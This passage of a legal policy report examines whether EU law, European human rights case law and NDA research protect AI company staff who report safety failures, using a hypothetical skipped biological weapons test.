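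That link took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, employees could rely on the directive only if an AI problem also broke a rule in a field the directive already covered, such as data protection. The European Commission warned employees that they had no legal protection against retaliation if they breached an NDA by reporting an infringement of the AI Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*.

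A week before that date, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed most rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, because technical standards were delayed. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, gives the new dates as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendments did not change Article 87. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that dates the amendments did not address stayed the same, and the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general application date.

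The postponement still affects whistleblowers indirectly. A company cannot yet breach a high-risk rule that does not apply until December 2027, so an employee who reports non-compliance now would have to argue that a breach was very likely to occur. This matters less to people who work on the most capable models, because the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

One of those rules, Article 55 of the AI Act, bears directly on the skipped test. It requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to evaluate the models, including by testing them as an attacker would, and to assess and reduce the risks. The act presumes such a risk if a company used more than 10^25 computing operations to train the model, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. A company that put such a model on the European market without running its only test of whether the model could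 help with biological weapons would probably have broken Article 55. Version B could therefore be unlawful in Europe, although it is lawful in California.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel on 24 November 2025, according to AI CERTs. Anyone with a professional connection to a company the office supervises can use the channel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can remain anonymous while they report in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

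eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists the deadlines the AI Office has set itself. It confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Because the AI Office belongs to an EU institution, a report to it earns the same protection as one to a national authority.

An engineer in California can also use the channel. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, the directive protects people from retaliation only if their contract is governed by EU law. The Californian engineer would have to rely on American law, but section 1102.5 protects reports about violations of American rules, not European ones. An anonymous report may be the safest choice for that engineer.

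Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to follow up a tip by inspecting the premises of companies that sell most kinds of AI system built on their own general-purpose models, copying their records and asking staff for explanations. But it is not publicly known how many people have used its reporting channel, or whether any case began with a report through it.

### Dangers that break no rule

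The directive does not protect a report about a serious danger if the company has neither broken EU law nor defeated that law's purpose. Version B would be lawful in Europe if the company had run two other biological weapons tests that satisfied Article 55 and skipped a third that the engineer thought more realistic. The engineer may be right that the third test would have revealed a danger, but the report would express disagreement with a lawful decision rather than disclose a breach. However, an engineer who reasonably thought the first two tests were inadequate under Article 55 would still be protected, even if a court later found them adequate.

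Member states may protect more than the directive requires, and some do. Irish law covers danger to the health or safety of any individual, much as British law does, and several American AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. French law covers a threat to the general interest. A report about the missing test could therefore qualify in Dublin or Paris even if omitting the test was lawful, although the directive itself would not cover it. An engineer in a country that adopted only the minimum would need another source of protection.

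### The exception for trade secrets

A separate EU law, the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, gives companies remedies against people who take or reveal their secrets. Article 5 requires courts to refuse those remedies if the person revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. The article also protects free expression, including by the media.

This exception is wider than the American trade secret immunity in two ways. It does not limit who may receive the secret, so it can cover disclosure to a journalist. And because it lists misconduct and wrongdoing alongside illegal activity, an employee can argue that it applies to conduct that broke no law.

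The Trade Secrets Directive does not define misconduct. Managers would probably commit it if they deleted a test from the schedule because they feared the result, but probably not if they honestly judged the test redundant. The directive's exception for revealing misconduct blocks only the remedies in that directive, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. An employee who reports a breach of EU law has a second and better protection, because the whistleblower directive treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful if the report meets that directive's conditions.

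### Six criteria from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, hears complaints against the 46 countries that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression. An employee can complain to the court that the state wrongly punished a disclosure or failed to protect the person who made it, but cannot sue a company there.

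The court first set out its approach to whistleblowers in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, gave a newspaper two letters. One suggested that a senior politician had put pressure on prosecutors over a case against police officers. The office dismissed him, and the court found that this violated his freedom of expression. It considered six questions:

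1. whether he had another effective way to raise the matter;
2. how strong the public interest in the information was;
3. whether the information was authentic;
4. how much harm the disclosure did to the employer;
5. whether he acted in good faith;
6. how severe the punishment was.

The court's later decisions depended heavily on the facts of each case. It sided with Brigitte Heinisch, a German nurse whose employer dismissed her after she reported dangerous staff shortages in a home for the elderly. But it ruled against Lothar Gawlik, a doctor in Liechtenstein who had told prosecutors that a colleague was killing patients. Gawlik had relied on electronic files, and would have seen that he was wrong if he had also checked the paper ones.

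### Halet's sixteen documents

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, which obtained favourable tax treatment for multinational companies. In 2012 a television programme exposed these arrangements, using some of the 45,000 pages that a colleague had copied. Halet then contacted the programme's journalist and gave him 16 more documents, 14 of them tax returns. The journalist used some of them in a second programme the next year.

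PwC identified Halet and reached a settlement with him. It limited its claim to a symbolic one euro, but he had to let it register a €10 million mortgage over his assets. PwC dismissed him at the end of 2014. A criminal court then gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a €1,000 fine. An appeals court kept only the fine. It accepted that he had acted in good faith and that the documents were genuine, but held that they added too little to the debate to outweigh the harm to PwC. Judges acquitted the colleague of handing over his documents because they accepted that he was a whistleblower.

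In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the court's most important cases, held by twelve votes to five that Luxembourg had violated Halet's freedom of expression. It awarded him €15,000, plus €40,000 for his costs.

The majority thought the appeals court had undervalued the documents. Ordinary readers could understand a tax return far more easily than a complex tax agreement, and these returns belonged to companies they had heard of. The documents still had value even though the debate was already under way, since people sometimes have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts. Against this, PwC had suffered some damage to its reputation, but there was no sign of lasting harm. After a difficult year, its turnover had grown and it had hired many more staff.

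The judges also revised the six criteria. A court must now count all the harm a disclosure causes, including harm to customers and to the public interest in preventing theft and keeping professional secrets. This change favours employers, though Halet still won. Another change favours employees by letting them go directly to an outside recipient and, where necessary, to the media if the employer's normal business is lawful but objectionable, because complaining to a manager is unlikely to stop it.

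The court also recognised three kinds of information that may justify a disclosure. Information about unlawful conduct carries the most weight, followed by information about conduct that is lawful but "reprehensible", and then by information that starts a public debate about whether the public interest has been harmed.

### The dissenting judges

Four of the five dissenters wrote a joint opinion, objecting mainly to the last category. They argued that almost anything can start a debate, including a politician's bank balance or a leader's illness, and that professionals keep such facts secret for good reason. Neither employees nor prosecutors, they said, could predict how a court would treat such facts. They also thought the majority did not need to create the category, because PwC's practices were at least reprehensible. In their view, Luxembourg's judges had applied the *Guja* criteria faithfully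 and were entitled to find that Halet's documents added little.

The majority's reasoning partly answers this. Judges must consider what a duty of secrecy protects before deciding whether the public interest outweighs it, so a doctor could not reveal a patient's illness just because people were curious. Information in the third category also carries the least weight. But this does not make the outcome easier to predict, and on that point the dissenters have the better argument. Voorhoof (2023), in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Halet v. Luxembourg*, called the judgment highly protective of whistleblowers, whereas Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argued that it still fell short. Both views are reasonable, because the court protected Halet generously but its test leaves other employees with little certainty that they would be protected too.

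### The engineer, the silent regulator and the journalist

Suppose the test engineer works in the EU for a company that sells the model there. In version A, the company skipped its only biological weapons test and recorded the test as complete in the documents it keeps for the AI Office. On 1 September 2026, the engineer reports this to the AI Office. By early December, the Office has acknowledged the report but done nothing else, and the engineer tells a journalist.

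The engineer has a strong case under the directive. Skipping the test probably broke Article 55, and three months have passed without appropriate action. The company could not enforce the NDA against the engineer for giving the interview, provided the engineer revealed only what was needed to show that the test was skipped. If the AI Office had good reason to take six months, the engineer would have to wait until March 2027 or show that the danger was imminent or manifest. If it had opened a serious investigation in November, the engineer could not go public just because the model was still on sale.

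The Strasbourg criteria lead to the same result in version A. The engineer tried an official channel first, and the reported conduct was unlawful. A judge would ask whether the engineer had checked that no other team ran the test, because Gawlik lost for failing to make a similar check. Giving the interview without payment would support the engineer's claim of good faith. The company might lose customers, but it would struggle to argue that this outweighed the public's interest in knowing about a false safety record. The harm weighed against disclosure would be much greater if the newspaper printed the test questions, because the court now counts danger to the public as well as loss to the employer.

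In the lawful version B, where the company ran two adequate tests and skipped a third, the directive does not protect an engineer who knows that no rule was broken. The AI Office may have done nothing because it had no power to act, which would help the engineer under the Strasbourg criteria by suggesting that no official channel would have worked. The outcome would then depend on why the company skipped the test. If managers expected a bad result and preferred not to see it, the conduct was arguably reprehensible, and the engineer would have a good case. If experts disagreed about whether the third test was useful, the engineer would have to rely on the third and weakest category of information.

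National judges should apply these criteria when a company sues, so the engineer might win without going to Strasbourg. Halet, who gave the journalist his documents in late 2012, won only in Strasbourg, in February 2023, more than eight years after he lost his job.

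## Whether unenforceable clauses still silence people

If the test engineer reads the NDA and decides that calling California's Attorney General is too risky, the clause has prevented the report, even though a judge would very probably have refused to enforce it against that call. No court will learn that the engineer stayed silent. Lawyers call silence caused by fear of legal consequences a chilling effect, whether or not the company could carry out the threat.

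An engineer might stay quiet because they wrongly believe the clause forbids reporting a risk. They might know that it doesn't, but dread paying a lawyer to prove it. Or they might expect to win any lawsuit but fear that no AI company would hire them again. These reasons need different remedies, because a lawyer can correct a false belief in an hour but can't make other companies hire the engineer.

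### What a likely victory can cost

Suppose the engineer has left the company with $3 million in vested equity, and an old clause lets the company cancel the equity of anyone who reveals confidential information. As in version A, the company lied about the missing test, and the engineer wants to tell the Attorney General. A lawyer thinks the company would have a 5 per cent chance of winning if it tried to enforce the clause. These figures are invented.

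The expected loss of equity is 5 per cent of $3 million, or $150,000. An engineer who wins only keeps what they already had. Even if winning also brought $100,000 in compensation, a 95 per cent chance of it would be worth $95,000, less than the expected loss. The engineer would also have to pay for a defence, since each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers.

| What the engineer fears | Assumption | Expected loss |
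|---|---|---|
| Losing the equity, if the engineer wrongly thinks the clause is as likely as not to hold | 50% of $3 million | $1,500,000 |
| Losing the equity, on the lawyer's estimate | 5% of $3 million | $150,000 |
| Legal fees, even after winning | $200,000 if the company sues | $200,000 |
| Two years without work in the industry | 20% of $1 million | $200,000 |

Good advice reduces the feared loss of equity by 90%, but the engineer still faces an expected loss of $550,000 from the other three rows together. That total assumes the company is certain to sue. If the chance of a lawsuit is one in five, the expected loss from equity and legal fees combined is $70,000, but the career risk is still $200,000 because it doesn't depend on a lawsuit.

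Averages also understate how much people fear losing nearly everything. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that he risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers. Someone in that position might reasonably give up far more than $150,000 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of such a loss. And a company that controls share sales can exclude a former employee from them without going to court, so the lawyer's estimate may be too low.

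### What GAO's interviews found

From June 2024 to March 2026, GAO studied what encourages private-sector employees to report wrongdoing to the federal government and what discourages them. It interviewed officials at the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law and more than 20 federal bans on retaliation. It also interviewed six organisations with experience of such reports, including Whistleblower Aid, which helps people make disclosures, and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. GAO chose the agencies and organisations by judgement, not at random.

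Most of the six organisations in GAO's study said that NDAs discourage reports when they are too restrictive or fail to specify which reports they allow. They said a court will probably not enforce a very broad NDA, but the people who signed it may not know that. Most also cited fear of retaliation. Specialists from two organisations said the cost of a lawyer may put people off, and one said that being blacklisted across a whole industry is worse than trouble at the current job. GAO found evidence for these fears, but six organisations are too few to show which is most common.

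The FTC's evidence is more direct because its officials deal with people who have signed NDAs. Some told the agency that an NDA prevented them from talking, and some refused to cooperate or limited what they said. At least some people seem to have obeyed their NDAs even though the FTC had published its view that clauses obstructing its investigations are unenforceable.

Even when employees say an NDA kept them silent, it is uncertain whether the NDA was the cause. The FTC has no power to protect people from retaliation, and an employee who is afraid of being fired may find it easier to blame the NDA.

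Other people answered the FTC's questions but told the company first, because their NDA required them to report any contact with law enforcement. Officials said this gave the company time to prepare its answers and shape testimony. If the test engineer's NDA had a similar term, the Attorney General might hear about the missing test only after the managers had agreed on an explanation.

GAO did not estimate how many reports the government missed because of NDAs. It did not report how many people refused to talk to the FTC, and the agencies' records could not include people who never contacted anyone. An estimate would require comparing people who had similar information but different contracts. The study supports the view that NDAs deter some reports to government, but it cannot show how often they deter AI staff, partly because none of the four agencies is responsible for dangerous AI models.

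### Obeying a contract that a court would not enforce

Researchers have studied unenforceable promises more closely in noncompetes, which are agreements not to work for a competitor after leaving a job, than in confidentiality clauses. California has refused to enforce nearly all noncompetes since the nineteenth century, but employers there have continued to use them.

In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, Prescott and Bishara analysed nationally representative data on 11,500 people in the American labour force. People with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and those who moved were more likely to avoid competitors, whether or not their state enforced noncompetes. Employees in states that did not enforce them often gave the noncompete as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer.

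These are associations, so they don't prove that the contracts kept people in their jobs. Employers might ask for noncompetes mainly from people who were likely to stay anyway. But the reasons people gave for refusing offers are some evidence that the contracts had an effect.

Employees may fear an unenforceable clause because they mistakenly think it is enforceable, or because they correctly expect the employer to sue anyway. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that employees tend to believe noncompetes are enforceable, including their own, even when they clearly are not. The study concluded that this belief probably causes people to give up better jobs.

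Prescott and Starr also told employees in an experiment whether their noncompetes were enforceable. The information changed what people believed and what they said they would do, but an unenforceable noncompete still affected whether they would take a new job. Similarly, the engineer in the invented example has several reasons to hesitate even after getting accurate advice.

AI staff deciding whether to make a safety report may be more likely than the people in these studies to hold false beliefs about whether a clause is enforceable. A Californian with a noncompete only needs to learn that the state does not enforce it, while the test engineer has to know whether skipping the test broke a law, whether the recipient is one the statute lists, and whether a copied spreadsheet contains trade secrets. But a well-paid engineer can more easily afford a lawyer than most of the people studied.

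The comparison with noncompetes is also limited. In most of the United States, an employee is probably right to think the NDA forbids a newspaper interview about version B, in which the company broke no law. Better information about the law would not persuade that employee to speak, and it might even persuade a colleague who had planned to speak to stay quiet.

### Reviews of employers after states limited NDAs

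Laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois in 2019 and 2020 stopped employers from using NDAs to hide various kinds of unlawful conduct at work. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026, PNAS) examines whether workers then began to say more.

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, an earlier draft by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), used reviews that workers posted on the website Glassdoor from January 2015 to June 2021, about 3.7 million of them in the main analysis. Reviewers there rate an employer from one to five stars and describe its good and bad points. A separate survey of 33,000 workers showed how common NDAs were in each industry, from 41 per cent of workers in construction to 70 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services.

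The three states passed other laws against harassment at about the same time, so simply comparing them with other states could have confused the effects of those laws with the effects of the limits on NDAs. The researchers therefore also compared industries within each state. Suppose that after a law limiting NDAs took effect, ratings fell by 0.3 stars in an industry where NDAs were common and by 0.1 stars in one where they were rare, a difference of 0.2 stars. If the difference between those industries was 0.05 stars in states without such a law, the researchers would attribute the remaining 0.15 stars to the limits on NDAs.

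In the draft, the laws lowered the average rating by about 0.16 stars, or 5 per cent, in an industry with typical use of NDAs. The published estimate is about 6 per cent, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works. Workers also wrote roughly 8 per cent more about their employers' bad points, but no more about the good ones, and mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent.

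The increase in reviews mentioning harassment was small in absolute terms. In the draft, where the increase was 22 per cent, only 19 in every 1,000 reviews mentioned harassment on average, so the laws added about four more per 1,000. There was a larger change in reviewers' willingness to identify themselves. They hid their job titles in about 16 per cent of critical reviews, and the laws reduced this by roughly 3.6 percentage points. This greater openness would be harder to explain if the extra criticism had come only from worse workplaces.

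Reports to the government are closer to the test engineer's situation. Sockin and colleagues estimated that sexual harassment complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26 per cent after the laws took effect. In 1996, the First Circuit had held in *Astra* that promises not to communicate with the Commission were void. That ruling did not bind courts in these three states. But if the new laws caused the increase, some workers had probably been obeying promises that a court would not have enforced.

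This evidence is weaker than that from the reviews. The Commission's figures did not identify industries, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the limits on NDAs from those of the states' other harassment laws. Complaints from women had also begun to rise before the laws took effect. For workplace safety, the draft estimated a 43 per cent rise in OSHA inspections prompted by complaints, but the estimate was so imprecise that there may have been no change, and the pandemic gave workers new reasons to complain.

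The study gives good evidence that broad NDAs suppress criticism of employers and that laws limiting NDAs restore some of it. But its percentages should not be applied to safety reports at AI companies. Glassdoor reviews are anonymous and usually describe the writer's own experience. If an AI company skipped a biological weapons test, perhaps six people would know, and managers could easily guess which of them reported it. An AI engineer may have more to lose than a Glassdoor reviewer, though also more important information to disclose. The three laws also dealt with conduct such as harassment and discrimination, not with the danger a product poses to the public.

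### Surveys of AI workers

A survey that Movchan Agency published on its own blog in October 2026 appeared to show that silence about safety is normal in the AI industry. In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (2026) reported that 82 per cent of AI workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once.

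The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the 82 per cent could include people who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim as well as people who kept quiet about a missing weapons test. "AI worker" is also a broad description. Unless Movchan drew its sample from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the result cannot show how often their staff keep quiet.

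The survey also provides almost no evidence about NDAs, because its questions were about meetings inside the company. An NDA normally forbids telling outsiders, so the engineer would not break one by asking colleagues why a row in the spreadsheet is empty. Asked why they had stayed silent, 42 per cent of people cited fear of blacklisting and 40 per cent fear of losing equity or vesting, according to Mousicos. If those are shares of the people who had stayed silent, each reason applies to about a third of everyone surveyed.

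Employees can fear losing equity even when no contract forbids criticism, because dismissal also stops equity from vesting. A law cancelling every NDA in the industry would not remove that reason to keep quiet.

HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports on a 2026 survey of people who use AI at work, conducted by Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses. Of those surveyed, 28 per cent had seen these tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased results, and three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation. The respondents were mostly employees of companies that buy AI tools, not people who train models, and their answers too were about internal reports.

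AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about barriers to speaking up, disclosure channels and how concerns are evaluated. No results are public yet.

Silence will be hard to measure even with this survey. People who care about whistleblowing are probably more likely to answer, and the most frightened may not dare to. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI has to check that they work at these companies without identifying them. It plans to ask questions only insiders could answer and to look for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form. To separate the effect of NDAs from other causes of silence, a survey would also need a question about whether respondents would report the same danger if their contract explicitly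 allowed it.

### Plain notices, and employers that leave them out

An employer can most easily correct the engineer's false belief about the NDA with a notice such as "You may report suspected violations of law to the Attorney General without asking us first, and we will not treat the report as a breach of your NDA." This is more useful than a savings clause on page nine of a contract because the employee can understand it without interpreting the restrictions around it.

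Publicity seems to explain part of the change found in the employer-review study, but not most of it. Newspapers wrote more about NDAs shortly before and around the time the three state laws took effect. When Sockin and colleagues accounted for two years of earlier news coverage, the estimated effect of the laws on ratings fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect on hidden job titles by 27 per cent. In Prescott and Starr's experiment, accurate information likewise reduced the contract's influence but did not remove it.

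California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights. A company can display a notice at work and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or it can send every covered employee a written notice each year and make sure they acknowledge it. But a programmer who is not a covered employee may never receive a notice, and one about SB 53 alone would not explain their rights under section 1102.5.

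A legal duty to give notice also works only if employers comply. Under the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, federal agencies' NDAs with their own staff must state that they do not override the right to report wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general and certain others. The required statement mentions a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so it covers dangers that involve no violation of law. A review of NDAs at the IRS found that 17 of 22 lacked this statement.

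Required notices were missing from 77 per cent of the 22 agreements, at an agency whose own whistleblower office depends on people coming forward. A sample from one agency cannot show how often other employers omit notices, and the omissions do not prove that anyone kept quiet. But they do show that a statutory duty may achieve little if nobody checks the forms. A private company has a further reason to neglect its notices, because it may benefit from the employee's mistake and loses little by omitting the federal trade secret notice.

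OSHA avoids this problem by checking settlement agreements before they take effect. GAO reports that when an employee and employer settle a retaliation complaint, OSHA will not close its investigation if the settlement restricts reports to the government. OSHA's manual tells investigators to add wording that expressly permits such reports. A regulator could do the same for AI companies by requiring them to submit their standard NDAs and exit papers for review, which would take little work because each company uses only a few templates.

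### Whistleblowing policies that outsiders can read

Unlike a notice, which explains the law, a company's whistleblowing policy sets out who receives a report, who investigates it and what happens to a manager who retaliates. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading AI companies to have published its policy in full, though that count is now more than a year old.

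Publishing the policy lets people outside the company find gaps before someone needs to rely on it. A lawyer could notice that it covers illegal conduct but not version B, or that it rules out dismissal but does not mention share sales. A job applicant could compare two employers before signing either one's NDA. Former staff, who no longer have access to internal documents, could check whether the policy still covers them.

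Getting employees to trust a policy is harder. Most of the organisations GAO interviewed said accessible and confidential channels encourage people to report. Specialists from two of them wanted channels that managers cannot track, because many employers can monitor staff messages and find evidence of a disclosure. Another had seen organisations put someone known to retaliate in charge of receiving complaints. An engineer who knew about such an appointment would have reason to doubt the policy's promises.

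OpenAI's policy was already public when the company fired Tomek Korbak, yet it evidently did not settle what he could tell METR. If colleagues believe that the company fired him for doing his job, publishing the policy again will not reassure them. Evidence that the company had investigated complaints fairly and disciplined managers for retaliation might reassure them. A company could publish the number of such cases each year without naming anyone.

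### Releasing people from old clauses

A written release goes further than a notice because it changes the contract. In the invented example, the company could sign an amendment promising never to sue the engineer, cancel their equity or exclude them from share sales because of a good-faith safety report to a public authority. That would remove almost all of the $150,000 expected loss of equity, and the engineer could show the amendment to a judge if the company sued anyway.

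Informal assurances such as Google's are less reliable than a signed release. OpenAI sent former staff differing emails in May 2024, which left some unsure whether they had been released. A company that wants people to rely on a release should send everyone the same signed text, including people who left years ago, and should say in it that they may show it to others.

California's law on NDAs about unlawful workplace conduct applied to agreements that people had already signed, so it worked somewhat like a mass release from those agreements. The Illinois and New Jersey laws covered only new contracts.

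No known published study has measured whether the releases at OpenAI, or the letters that the SEC made KBR and CBRE send, led to more reports. An increase would be hard to interpret because companies often send such letters just after a scandal has made everyone more aware of the problem. A company could learn more by sending the release to randomly chosen groups of former staff a few weeks apart and comparing how many people in each group used its anonymous reporting channel before the later groups received theirs.

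The release in the example would also not reduce the $200,000 career risk. Another AI company might still reject the engineer for reporting an employer to the government, and it would not have to say so. Confidential reporting protects better against this risk, because a prospective employer cannot hold a report against someone if it never finds out who made it.
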